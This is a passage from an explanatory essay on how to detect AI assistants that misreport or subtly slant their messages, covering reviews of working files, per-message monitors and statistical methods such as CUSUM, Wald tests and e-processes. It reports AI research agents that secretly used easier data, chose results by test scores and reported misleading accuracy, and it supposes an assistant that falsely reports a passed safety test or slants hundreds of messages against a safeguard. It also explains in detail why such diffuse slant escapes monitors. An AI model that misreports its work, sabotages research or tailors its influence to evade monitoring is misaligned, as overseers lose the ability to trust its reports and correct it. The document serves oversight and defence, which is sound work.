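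A wholly invented paper is closer to a concentrated act than to diffuse manipulation, because a request for the raw data would expose it. The AI reviewers had only the paper and could not request the data or run experiments.

### The manuscript and the working files

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, measured how much a reviewer gains from seeing the work behind a paper. They studied two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from start to finish, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The systems had to sort sequences of colored shapes according to a hidden rule. The researchers had invented this task, so the systems could not have memorized the answers.

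Both systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, made serious methodological errors without anyone telling them to. In one test the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, which limited any honest method to about 80% or 70% accuracy. An earlier version of the study, a preprint by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), lists the individual runs, and The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs. It had often used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory once did something similar, according to its logs to speed up training or prototyping. A busy engineer might do the same, but the paper was still misleading.

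The systems also chose which results to report partly by looking at the final test scores, which exaggerates how well a method works. In one experiment, the researchers gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate projects and reversed their test scores, so that the project with the worst training results appeared to do best on the test. The system chose that project in 49% of trials, but had never chosen it before the reversal. A reader of the final paper would see one good result and not know about the other four projects.

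Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor to say whether projects contained a flaw. Half did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the manuscript, and 81.5% when it also had the logs and code.

The preprint reports somewhat lower totals (51.4% and 74.0%), but it gives separate results for four kinds of flaw, with 200 projects for each. The table shows how often the auditor flagged flawed projects and how often it wrongly flagged clean ones.

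| Kind of flaw | Flawed projects flagged, paper only | Clean projects flagged, paper only | Flawed projects flagged, with files | Clean projects flagged, with files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable test datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Letting test data into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing measures of success | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

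The auditor flagged clean projects about as often as flawed ones when it had only the paper. It was slightly more likely to report leaked test data in a clean project than in one that had the problem. Having the files helped it detect every kind of flaw, especially leaked test data, which a reviewer can see in the code. The files helped less with unsuitable datasets, perhaps because judging whether a test is too easy is partly a matter of opinion.

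Even with the files, the auditor in the preprint flagged 30% of clean projects overall. That many false alarms would be a serious burden where flaws are uncommon. If one project in 20 were flawed, only about 12% of the flagged projects would actually be flawed.

The 81.5% probably doesn't carry over directly to a company's own research. The auditor had written rules describing each flaw it was looking for, and the researchers had planted some of the flaws because the systems rarely or never produced those kinds on their own. The auditor in the preprint was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is far behind current models, so a newer model might do considerably better with the same files. It would have less room to improve if it saw only the manuscript, because it may become suspicious of a perfect score but cannot recover experiments that the paper doesn't mention.

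Deliberate sabotage is likely to be harder to catch than careless work. In Shenoy, Zang and colleagues' *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors with the full working record rated a random sabotaged project as more suspicious than a random honest one 59% of the time (an AUROC of 0.59), when guessing would give 50%. The best AI models reached an AUROC of about 0.74.

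### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer should have the data, the code and the rejected attempts as well as the message. With the data, the reviewer can check whether the numbers are right and whether the system used the whole dataset or only a convenient part. The code shows what the system did, which may differ from what it reported. The rejected attempts show whether the reported result is typical or the best of many. To check the safeguard memos, the reviewer would only need to count the runs in the log and compare the total with the memo.

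Literature summaries and recommendations also have working files, although people ask for these files less often. A summary's working files are the searches the system ran and the papers it found but left out. A recommendation's are the options the system considered and rejected, with its reasons. If the literature summary described earlier had come with a list of omitted papers, the reviewer could have checked whether any of them tested the method on stronger models.

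Luo and colleagues warn that their method may miss misconduct that leaves no trace in the logs or code. An assistant that writes its own log can leave things out of it, and a list of attempts it compiles afterwards is no more reliable than its other messages. Software that the assistant can't edit should therefore record the commands the assistant runs and the files it changes.

Even a complete log won't include experiments that nobody ran. As a simple precaution, before opening the report, reviewers can write down what they would have tried, because someone who has already read a clear account of two failed settings is less likely to think of a third.

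## What scoring one message at a time catches and misses

Working files help only if somebody opens them, and reviewers with a limited audit budget have to choose where to look. A per-message monitor guides that choice by scoring each message alone, without using earlier scores. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that influence spread over many interactions could evade monitoring built to spot discrete anomalies. A made-up month of messages shows how large the problem could be, and why the same method works well against a single blatant message.

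### One blatant message among 10,000

Suppose an AI assistant sends 10,000 messages a month, and its reviewers have time to read the 100 with the highest suspicion scores. That is 1%, about the share that Anthropic's monitors flagged in April 2026. If the scores of honest messages follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, only 1% of honest messages score above 2.33, so the reviewers read everything above that cut-off.

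One day the assistant falsely reports that a safety test ran and passed. Messages this blatant score 4 on average, with the same spread as honest ones. The cut-off is 1.67 standard deviations below 4, and about 95% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so the reviewers read such a report about 95% of the time. When they do, they open the test log, find no run, and know the report was false.

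The other 99 messages they read that month are honest, but these false alarms take only the time needed to read them. Reviewers who read only ten messages a month would still see the false report about 82% of the time.

If the assistant needed two false test reports to succeed, the reviewers would miss both only about 0.2% of the time, assuming the monitor's errors were independent. They may not be, since a monitor that overlooks one false report could easily overlook the next for the same reason.

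### What a small budget relies on

A small audit budget works here because the harm depends on one act, a reviewer can recognize that act, and finding it leads to a response. Gemini's file swap in the simulation by Lynch and colleagues would have met the first two conditions, because one look at the file was enough to reveal it.

The act also has to stand out from ordinary messages. If false reports scored 2 on average instead of 4, the reviewers would read only about 37% of them. In practice, honest messages also often get more extreme scores than a bell curve would predict. If 1% of them scored above 3.5, the cut-off would have to rise to 3.5, and the chance of reading the false report would fall from 95% to 69%. A company should therefore set its cut-off from the baseline, the scores its own honest messages receive, and check it again when the assistant starts a new kind of work.

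If a false report persuades a manager to release a model on Tuesday, a reviewer who catches it on Friday can't prevent the release. Catching it is still very useful, because the company can reverse the decision, withdraw the assistant and re-examine its other work.

### Five hundred slightly slanted messages

In another month, the assistant sends no blatant messages but slants 500 of its 10,000 slightly against a safeguard. One plays down a good result, for example, and another mentions the safeguard's cost before its benefits. The slanted messages score 0.3 on average, with the same spread as before, and the 9,500 honest ones still average 0.

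With the cut-off at 2.33, the reviewers receive about 95 honest messages (1% of 9,500) and about 11 slanted ones (2.1% of 500). The other 489 slanted messages go unread. The total of 106 is slightly over the budget of 100, and reviewers who stop at 100 would read about 10 slanted messages and 90 honest ones. The six extra messages wouldn't attract attention, because the count would typically vary by about ten from month to month by chance.

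The monitor helps somewhat, since a message above the cut-off has about a 10% chance of being slanted, compared with 5% for a message picked at random. But to catch half of the slanted messages, the company would have to lower the cut-off to 0.3. The monitor would then flag 250 slanted messages and about 3,630 honest ones, so the reviewers would have to read about 3,900, or 39 times their budget.

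### Why the reviews achieve so little

By one measure, the reviewers do better in this month than in the month with the false report, because about ten of the 100 messages they read are bad, compared with at most one. Yet they would probably finish the month without realizing anything was wrong.

A slanted message's score usually carries little information. A typical one scores 0.3, and a slanted message is only about 1.05 times as likely as an honest one to get that score. A reviewer who thought there was a 5% chance that the message was slanted should raise that to about 5.2% after seeing the score. The false report, by contrast, scores 4, and a blatant message is about 3,000 times as likely as an honest one to get that score.

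The reviewers also see only the messages that score above 2.33, and most of those are honest ones that happen to look odd, such as a blunt recommendation to cancel a test. Even if the reviewers recognized all 11 slanted messages among them, they would not know how many scored below the cut-off. The 11 could be all the slanted messages sent that month, or 11 of 500. A random sample would give a better estimate of the total.

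The reviewers probably wouldn't recognize all 11 anyway. A reviewer can catch a false test report because it contradicts a log, but an assistant that mentions a drawback before a benefit hasn't contradicted anything.

Finally, catching one slanted message does not undo the influence of the others. If the reviewers corrected all 11, and each slanted message had about the same influence, roughly 98% of the month's influence would remain. Catching the single false report would do more, because the assistant's plan depended on it.

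A result in statistics shows that this mismatch is not peculiar to the numbers in the example. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, studied how to tell whether a large set of noisy measurements contains any real signals. One method looks only at the largest measurement. Another adds up the squares of all of them. The best choice depends on how many signals there are:

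- With up to roughly the fourth root of the number of measurements, looking at the largest is about as good as any method. For 10,000 measurements, that means up to about 10 signals.
- With more than roughly the square root, or about 100 signals in 10,000, the total is about as good as any method.
- Between these limits, a third method does better, which checks whether unusually many measurements are fairly high.

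With 10,000 measurements, a single signal has to be about 4.3 standard deviations high for the largest measurement to reveal it, but about 10 for the total to do so. Looking at the top scores is therefore better for catching one blatant message, while adding up the scores is better for catching 500 slanted ones. These thresholds are only a rough guide at 10,000 measurements, because they come from limits that hold as the number grows very large. They also apply only to detecting whether any signal is present, which is easier than identifying the slanted messages.

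### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured something similar outside AI in a 2024 paper in *Science*, which estimated how much various Facebook posts discouraged Americans from getting a COVID-19 vaccine. They compared links that fact-checkers had flagged as false or misleading with unflagged links that suggested the vaccine was dangerous.

They treated a link's impact as a combination of how persuasive it was and how many people saw it. To measure persuasion, they ran two survey experiments, which the news site VaccineNation describes in *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing a piece of misinformation lowered people's stated intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. In the second,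 10,122 people took part in a similar test of 90 widely shared articles. How strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful consistently predicted its effect. Once the researchers took this into account, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.

They then used people's ratings and language software to predict the effect of 13,206 links popular in the first three months of 2021, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). Finally, they combined each prediction with Facebook's count of how many people had viewed the link.

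Flagged links received 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views for all the links. They lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user, while unflagged skeptical links lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. CIDRAP, an infectious disease research center at the University of Minnesota, reported these figures in *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. One *Chicago Tribune* headline, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links. Readers could learn from the article that the cause of death was uncertain, but MIT Sloan notes that most people who saw the headline probably never opened it.

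Fact-checking was well suited to finding the worst individual posts, since flagged links did more harm per view. Facebook also showed flagged posts to fewer people, which is one reason they had so few views, so some of the 46-fold gap may exist because flagging worked. Similarly, if a company finds few blatantly manipulative messages from its assistant, monitoring may be part of the reason, but the company has learned little about the slanted ones.

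The estimate has some weaknesses. The researchers predicted the effects of most links instead of testing them, and they measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. They also had no data on videos, photos or posts without links, so VaccineNation describes the total as a lower bound.

The comparison with an AI assistant is not exact either. The headlines came from many publishers, and a few reached tens of millions of people. An assistant's message may reach only one team, so any large effect would have to come from many messages to the same people.

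### False alarms in a working classifier

A monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of honest messages that it flags. In the invented month this was 1%, because the reviewers' budget set the cut-off. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) measured the rate for a real classifier that checked a chatbot's replies one turn at a time. The study's 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation. The researchers had told the chatbot to use a manipulative pattern, such as flattery or a slanted comparison of two hotels, in ten of the 28 replies each participant saw.

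The classifier flagged about 4.4 of the 18 replies that were supposed to be clean and missed about 1.3 of the ten manipulative ones. These error counts are approximate because the chatbot did not always follow its instructions. Two of the researchers checked a sample of replies, and each found a manipulative pattern in 88% of those that should have had one and 2% of those that should not have.

About two-thirds of the alarms were correct, but more than a third of all the replies were manipulative. If the same classifier read the 10,000 messages in the example and made errors at the same rate, it would flag about 440 of the 500 slanted messages and about 2,330 honest ones. Only about one alarm in six would be correct, because bad messages would be rarer. With one bad message in 10,000, there would be about 2,460 false alarms for one correct one. The classifier also gave each reply a category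 but no score, so reviewers could not have started with the most suspicious alarms.

A monitor's early test results can also overstate its accuracy. The researchers chose this classifier from nine candidates because it agreed with their plan for 92% of the replies in a trial, but in the experiment, agreement fell to about 80%. Another candidate caught all 30 manipulative replies in the trial but also flagged 54 of the 60 clean ones. Before relying on a monitor, a company should ask how many manipulative messages it catches and how many clean ones it flags, both measured on messages that weren't used to choose it.

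Recipients are the only other people likely to catch manipulation in messages that reviewers don't read. In the experiment, participants could flag any reply they thought was manipulative, but 120 of the 150 flagged none of the manipulative ones.

One kind of warning did help, however. When the classifier raised an alarm, some participants saw a warning they could dismiss. They followed 53.7% of the chatbot's slanted suggestions, compared with 71.7% for people who had no warnings, but they were not significantly more likely to flag the replies. Warnings that made people write a response before continuing did not do significantly better than no warnings.

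A per-message score may therefore be useful to the person who receives the message, even if it is too weak to justify a reviewer's time. But each group had only 30 people, and the study lasted 30 to 40 minutes. An operator who saw false alarms on a quarter of honest messages every day would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

### What a better monitor would change

A company could respond by improving its monitor. The table shows what this would achieve in the month with 500 slanted messages, if the reviewers still read 100.

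| Average score of slanted messages | AUROC | Slanted messages read | Slanted messages unread | Messages to read to catch half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 10 | 490 | 3,880 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 35 | 465 | 1,760 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 85 | 415 | 470 |
| Always above honest messages | 1.00 | 100 | 400 | 250 |

Raising the average from 0.3 to 1 would be a big improvement. More than a third of the messages the reviewers read would be slanted, and somebody might notice if those all leaned against the same safeguard. The number of messages scoring above the old cut-off of 2.33 would rise from the usual 100 to about 141, too large an increase to put down to chance. But 465 slanted messages would still go unread, and catching half of all slanted messages would take nearly 18 times as many reviews. Even a perfect monitor would leave 400 unread, because there are more slanted messages than reviews.

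An average of 1 may also be optimistic for now. Shenoy and colleagues measured AUROCs on sabotaged research of 0.59 for human auditors and about 0.74 for the best AI models. If scores behaved as they do in this example, those AUROCs would correspond to averages of about 0.3 and 0.9. A monitor reading one message has much less information than those auditors had.

The company would also have to improve the monitor's ability to detect influence itself. Given what Akbulut and colleagues found about manipulative wording, a monitor could become much better at spotting appeals to guilt and false urgency but hardly any better at spotting influence.

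### Slant that no single message contains

Some slant can be seen only by comparing messages. Suppose an assistant asks for three more runs whenever a safeguard does well and accepts one run whenever it does badly. Asking for more runs is good practice, and accepting one may be reasonable when time is short. The slant comes from holding good results to a stricter standard, which a monitor that reads each message alone cannot detect.

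The same can happen when a system passes on other people's results. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a computer model of a method the tobacco industry used. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasized research favorable to smoking. Much of the research the industry promoted this way was independent.

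In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. They share their results, and policy makers update their beliefs according to the rules of probability. A propagandist also sees the results and passes on to the policy makers only those that make the new treatment look worse.

The propagandist doesn't have to invent or alter anything, because there are always some real results that make the new treatment look worse. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each test has ten patients, about 26% of tests will have fewer than five successes. In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly concluded that the new treatment was better while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse.

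As with the slanted summary of five papers, checking each message against its source would find no errors. A monitor could give higher scores to bad news about the new treatment, but it would then flag honest bad news just as readily. A long run of bad news would not prove a slant on its own either, because an honest messenger would send the same news if the treatment really was worse. To find the slant, someone has to compare the results the propagandist passed on with those it left out.

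The policy makers in the model did not consider that someone might have selected the evidence, and real operators might be more suspicious. Weatherall and colleagues also found that policy makers were harder to mislead when they heard from more of the scientists directly. An operator who regularly looks at raw results, or asks the colleagues who produced them, should have some of the same protection.

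## Adding up weak evidence across messages

The 500 slanted messages in the invented month score on average only 0.3 higher than the honest ones, but they are all slanted in the same direction, while random variation in the honest scores tends to cancel out. A monitor that adds up scores can therefore detect a slant that no single score reveals. This is a form of stateful monitoring, which carries evidence forward from one message or session to the next. It needs little storage, since one running number per series of messages may be enough. It is harder to decide how to combine the scores and which messages to combine.

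### Why a plain average fails

A weighted average of message scores can never exceed the highest single score, so averaging cannot add up weak evidence across messages. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, calls this the weighted-average ceiling and studies it in a filter that blocks users who try, over several turns, to talk a chatbot out of its rules. The filter scores each turn from 0 to 1 and blocks a conversation that reaches 0.7. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is still 0.5 after 400 turns, whatever the weights. In a trial with nine handwritten attacks, five had a suspicious phrase in every turn but averaged between 0.3 and 0.5, so they would have got through.

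The threshold causes the failure as much as the averaging does. A threshold of 0.7 suits a single turn, but an average of many scores varies much less than one score and needs a lower threshold. In the invented month, the average of 500 honest messages would typically be within 0.045 of zero, so an average of 0.3 would stand out clearly. A monitor could use averages if it lowered the threshold as messages accumulated, but this amounts to adding up the scores.

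Corll's own formula starts from the highest-scoring turn and adds to it:

score = highest turn + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × (kinds of suspicious phrase − 1) + bonuses

The bonuses are 0.2 if the scores rise over three or more turns in a row and 0.7 if the user keeps resending nearly the same message. Four turns that all score 0.5 for the same kind of phrase now get 0.95, and the filter blocks them. A single match of 0.3 in four turns gets 0.41 and passes.

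The formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from phrases in a collection of known jailbreaks, which are messages designed to make a model break its rules, so real attacks could be harder to catch. The filter looks for fixed phrases, and it found none of the attacks in two other collections that used innocuous wording, as slanted research advice would.

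The formula also limits how much repetition can raise the score, because it uses the share of matching turns rather than their number. If they make up the same share of the conversation, 400 matching turns add no more than four. However often a user repeats a phrase that scores 0.2, the conversation can't score above 0.65 without a bonus or a second kind of phrase. When Corll raised the weight on persistence from 0.375 to 0.4, the share of attacks caught jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%, because conversations full of 0.3 phrases could then reach 0.7. To catch diffuse manipulation, a monitor needs a total that keeps rising as evidence accumulates.

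Like Corll's filter, most of the detectors described below protect models from their users. Others stop agents that are failing at a task. Their developers did not test either kind on an assistant's messages to its operators.

### Weighing each message by its evidence

The amount to add for each message should depend on how strong its evidence is. The likelihood ratio measures this: it is how many times likelier a score would be if the message were slanted than if it were honest. Ratios from independent messages multiply, so their logarithms add. For the bell curves in the example, a message with score x has a log-likelihood ratio of

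0.3x − 0.045

where 0.045 is half of 0.3 squared. A score of 1 adds 0.255 to the total, and a score of −1 takes away 0.345. Slanted messages score 0.3 on average, so each adds 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.045 on average. Honest messages average zero, so each takes away 0.045.

The random variation from one message to the next is 0.3, much larger than the drift of 0.045 per message. But the total drift grows in proportion to the number of messages, while the total random variation grows only with the square root of that number. After 150 slanted messages, the drift adds up to about 6.8 and the random variation is typically about 3.7.

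Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, turned such a total into a test that can stop at any message. Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm and a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real slant. Wald's test then works as follows:

1. Start the total at zero and add each message's log-likelihood ratio.
2. If the total reaches 6.9, the logarithm of 0.99/0.001, conclude that the messages are slanted.
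3. If it falls to −4.6, the logarithm of 0.01/0.999, conclude that they are honest.
4. Otherwise, wait for the next message.

At 0.045 a message, a slanted series takes about 150 messages on average to reach 6.9, and an honest one takes about 100 to reach −4.6. A test with a fixed number of messages would need about 330 in either case. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Sequential analysis*, a sequential test needs roughly half as many observations on average as the best fixed-size test when both error rates are at most 3%, and Wald showed that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer on average. About one slanted series in 20 would still take more than 300 messages.

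In the invented month, Wald's test would typically raise the alarm less than a third of the way through the 500 slanted messages, without anyone having read one. But this requires every message in the series to be slanted. Only 5% of the month's full traffic is slanted, so the average score across it is 0.015. Each message would then lower the running total by about 0.04 on average, and the test would soon reach the threshold for judging the assistant honest.

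### When the slant starts partway through

Wald's test also assumes that a series is slanted from the first message or not at all. But an assistant might send 2,000 honest messages and start slanting them when a particular decision comes up. By then the test would almost certainly have stopped and classified the series as honest. If the company had kept the total running instead, it would be at about −90, and it would take more than 2,000 slanted messages to raise it to 6.9.

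CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 as a way of inspecting factory output. The formula is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

- S(t) is the total after message t, starting from S(0) = 0.
- x(t) is the suspicion score of message t, measured from the baseline.
- k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts from every score, so that honest messages pull the total down. The usual choice is half the shift the monitor is looking for, here 0.15.
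- The maximum with zero wipes out any credit from past good behavior.

The monitor raises an alarm when S(t) reaches a threshold, h. With k at 0.15, each step is the log-likelihood ratio divided by 0.3, so CUSUM adds the same evidence as Wald's test in different units. Six messages might go like this:

| Message | Score | Score − 0.15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.05 | 0 |
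| 3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

After message 2 the total would have been −0.40, so CUSUM resets it to zero. The total always equals the largest sum the monitor could have reached by starting at any earlier message, so nobody has to guess when a slant began. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets out this equivalence. The last reset also gives an estimate of when the change happened, so if an alarm came at message 6, a reviewer would begin reading at message 3. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this standard rule to find where the hostile part of a prompt starts.

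A total of 1.30 is far below the alarm threshold, h, of 19.3. At that threshold, an honest assistant would cause a false alarm about once every 10,000 messages, and a steady slant of 0.3 would cause a real one after about 114 messages on average. CUSUM is quicker here than Wald's test partly because this setting allows more false alarms. CUSUM will always raise a false alarm eventually if an honest series runs long enough.

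*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM to detect users who lead a chatbot step by step toward harmful content. At each turn, the detector reads the internal activity of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and estimates the risk that the model is about to comply. It converts the risk to log-odds, log(risk / (1 − risk)), subtracts the average log-odds from harmless conversations, and adds the result to a CUSUM total. If the total is high but below the alarm threshold, the detector simulates the next three turns, once with a hostile user and once with a harmless one, and raises the alarm early if the outcomes differ enough.

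On the largest of three test collections, with about 30,000 attacks, the detector caught 88.7% of attacks and flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations on the same topics. On average, it raised an alarm 1.11 turns before the model complied. Without CUSUM, it caught 93.8% of attacks and raised alarms slightly earlier, but it flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations. Adding up evidence therefore mainly reduced false alarms, though it also made the detector miss more attacks.

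A company could not use the same settings to detect diffuse manipulation. The conversations in that collection averaged about five turns, and five slanted messages would add only about 0.2 to a log-likelihood total that has to reach 6.9. The company would have to carry the total over from one conversation to the next.

It would also need a larger allowance. Yan and colleagues subtract only the harmless average, which sets k to zero in the example. This hardly matters over five turns, but over hundreds of honest messages the total would drift upward by chance. With h still at 19.3, a false alarm would come about once every 420 honest messages instead of once every 10,000.

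### Looking at the total after every message

Staff with a running total will want to check it often, but with an ordinary significance test, each check is another chance of a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced checks at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% raise the real rate to about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking forever is certain to get a false alarm.

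An e-process is a running measure of evidence without this problem. It starts at 1 and never goes below zero, and if the assistant is honest, its expected value is at most 1 at whatever point someone decides to stop. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each message being slanted, at odds that are fair if the messages are honest. With fair odds the gambler can't expect a profit, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. In general, if α is the false-alarm rate a company will accept,

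the chance that an honest series ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

This is Ville's inequality, which the textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) covers in detail. It is useful for monitoring because the bound holds however often one checks. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) relies on it to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough. The threshold 1/α can be stricter than necessary. According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), someone who commits in advance to a last message can use a lower threshold, but may lose the guarantee by continuing past that message.

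In the example, a score of 1 turns the gambler's $1 into $1.29, and a score of −1 turns it into 71 cents. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios from Wald's test, so, as in that test, reaching $1,000 takes about 150 slanted messages. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-valuator* that no other e-process grows faster on average, on a log scale, when the bad scores follow the assumed distribution.

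Nobody knows in advance how large a slant will be. A gambler who bets on a shift of 0.3 slowly loses money if the true shift is 0.1. But the gambler can split a starting dollar equally among bets on shifts of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and the combined money is still an e-process. If the true shift is 0.3, splitting the dollar delays the alarm by at most about 25 messages compared with betting it all on 0.3.

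The method also works for monitors that give only a yes or no. The *AI Watchdog* classifier flagged about 24% of clean replies, and about 47% of all replies when ten in 28 were manipulative. If the classifier's errors were independent, a monitor that bet on a rise from 24% to 47% would need about 60 replies, or about two participants' conversations, to reach $1,000.

### E-processes on real agents

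Because real scores don't follow known bell curves, Sadhuka and colleagues learned the likelihood ratios from a few hundred past agent runs with known outcomes. They then used the ratios to spot runs that would end in a wrong answer. Across six datasets and three agents, their method caught more failing runs and controlled false alarms better than thresholds on the raw scores. On one dataset, stopping runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

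Learned ratios are only approximate, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the false-alarm rate. Sadhuka and colleagues instead set the threshold from the highest totals that past successful runs reached. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, they need at least 59 successful runs. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000. An agent can complete thousands of coding tasks, but a company looking for diffuse manipulation is unlikely to have thousands of honest message series, each perhaps covering every message about one decision.

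*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns simple rules instead of using suspicion scores. One such rule fires when an agent repeats an earlier action and the tool reports a failure. The monitor bets that the rules will fire more often than they do in successful runs. In a test on a small coding agent, it saved 34.46% of the tokens and raised the share of correct results from 18.33% to 21.59%, but it also stopped 13.64% of the runs that would have succeeded.

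Accumulating evidence may not always beat a simple threshold. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Sadhuka and colleagues' method with a single well-chosen threshold on the latest score. On mathematics problems, the threshold did about as well and raised its alarms earlier. The version based on Ville's inequality exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate on one of the two models, at targets of 5% and 10%. But the other version caught the most attacks in conversations where people tried over several turns to get harmful answers.

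These results fit the difference between concentrated and diffuse problems, though the experiments did not set out to test it. One wrong step can ruin a mathematical solution, so a single low score may provide most of the available evidence. The models that produced the scores could also see everything up to that point, so even the simple threshold was not strictly per-message monitoring. Schirmer and colleagues add that the quality of a monitor's signal limits how well it can work. Adding up scores will not help if slanted and honest messages get the same ones.

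Companies also have to choose settings such as k and the threshold. A company that tries many settings and keeps the one that did best on past data will tend to overestimate how well it will work. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) describe tests, some based on e-processes, for finding settings that keep errors below a chosen limit with high probability.

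### Which messages to add together

Even a well-designed total will not reveal a slant if it includes too many honest messages. The total of n honest scores has a standard deviation of √n, and each slanted message adds 0.3, so m slanted messages in a group of n raise the total by 0.3 × m / √n standard deviations. The table groups the same month's messages in three ways.

| Messages added together | Number | Slanted | Standard deviations above baseline |
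|---|---|---|---|
| Those about the safeguard decision | 500 | 500 | 6.7 |
| Everything the assistant sent | 10,000 | 500 | 1.5 |
| Those to one of 50 recipients | 200 | 10 | 0.2 |

Chance alone would almost never produce 6.7. An honest assistant's traffic would reach 1.5 in about one month out of 15, and 0.2 is ordinary. Adding up the 50 recipients' totals doesn't help, because it gives the 1.5 for all traffic again.

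Grouping by recipient or session is easy because ordinary logs record both. Grouping by decision requires someone to record which decision each message bears on, which is often unclear. A note about a slow test might be routine maintenance or part of the case for dropping the test. Imperfect groups can still reveal the slant. If a group held all 500 slanted messages and 500 honest ones about something else, the total would be 4.7 standard deviations from what we would expect if every message were honest. With only 250 of the slanted messages and 250 honest ones, it would be 3.4.

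More groups also mean more chances of a false alarm. If the company divides the month's traffic into 20 groups of 500, it can keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 1 in 1,000 by raising each group's e-process threshold from 1,000 to 20,000. An alarm then takes about 220 slanted messages instead of 150, which is a modest drawback. But the company has to define the groups before it looks at the scores, because anyone who tries hundreds of groupings afterwards will find one that looks suspicious.

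Honest criticism of a poor safeguard might also score high, so an alarm does not prove that the messages are slanted. Someone still has to read them and check the working files, but the alarm shows which decision to examine.

However the messages are grouped, a small enough shift per message stays within the noise. Halving the shift quadruples the number of messages needed to detect it, and the decision may come before that many have been sent.

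### Correlated scores

All these calculations assume that the random part of each score is independent of the others, which is unlikely in practice. For example, a monitor might give slightly higher scores to any message that mentions cancelling a test. Every honest message about whether to cancel one would then score a little high for the same reason.

Even a very weak correlation between scores makes a slant much harder to detect. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.05, one score predicts only a quarter of a percent of the variation in another. But the standard deviation of the total of 500 honest scores rises from 22 to √(500 × (1 + 499 × 0.05)), or about 114. The slant still adds 150 to the total, which is now only 1.3 standard deviations instead of 6.7.

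More messages would not solve this. With 5,000 slanted messages, the slant would still stand out by 1.3 standard deviations, because the shared part of the scores grows as fast as the slant does. Correlation within short threads is much less harmful. If the 500 messages came in threads of ten, and scores were correlated (at 0.05) only within a thread, the slant would stand out by about 5.6 standard deviations.

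An e-process remains valid with correlated scores if the odds for each message are fair given all the earlier scores. Odds calculated as if correlated scores were independent will not be fair, and the running total can then reach 1,000 far more often than 1 time in 1,000.

The safest remedy is to measure how much the totals for whole groups of honest messages vary, instead of estimating it from single messages. Sadhuka and colleagues do this when they set a threshold from the highest totals of complete runs. This approach works only if future honest groups resemble past ones. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, doubts that this is usually true of deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier answers and developers update the models.

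### A wrong baseline

Adding up scores also adds up any error in the baseline. If honest messages average 0.05 but the company believes they average zero, 10,000 of them will total about 500 more than it expects. The standard deviation of that total should be only about 100, so an honest assistant appears to be five standard deviations above normal. An error of this size is easy to make, because a baseline estimated from 400 honest messages would typically be off by about 0.05.

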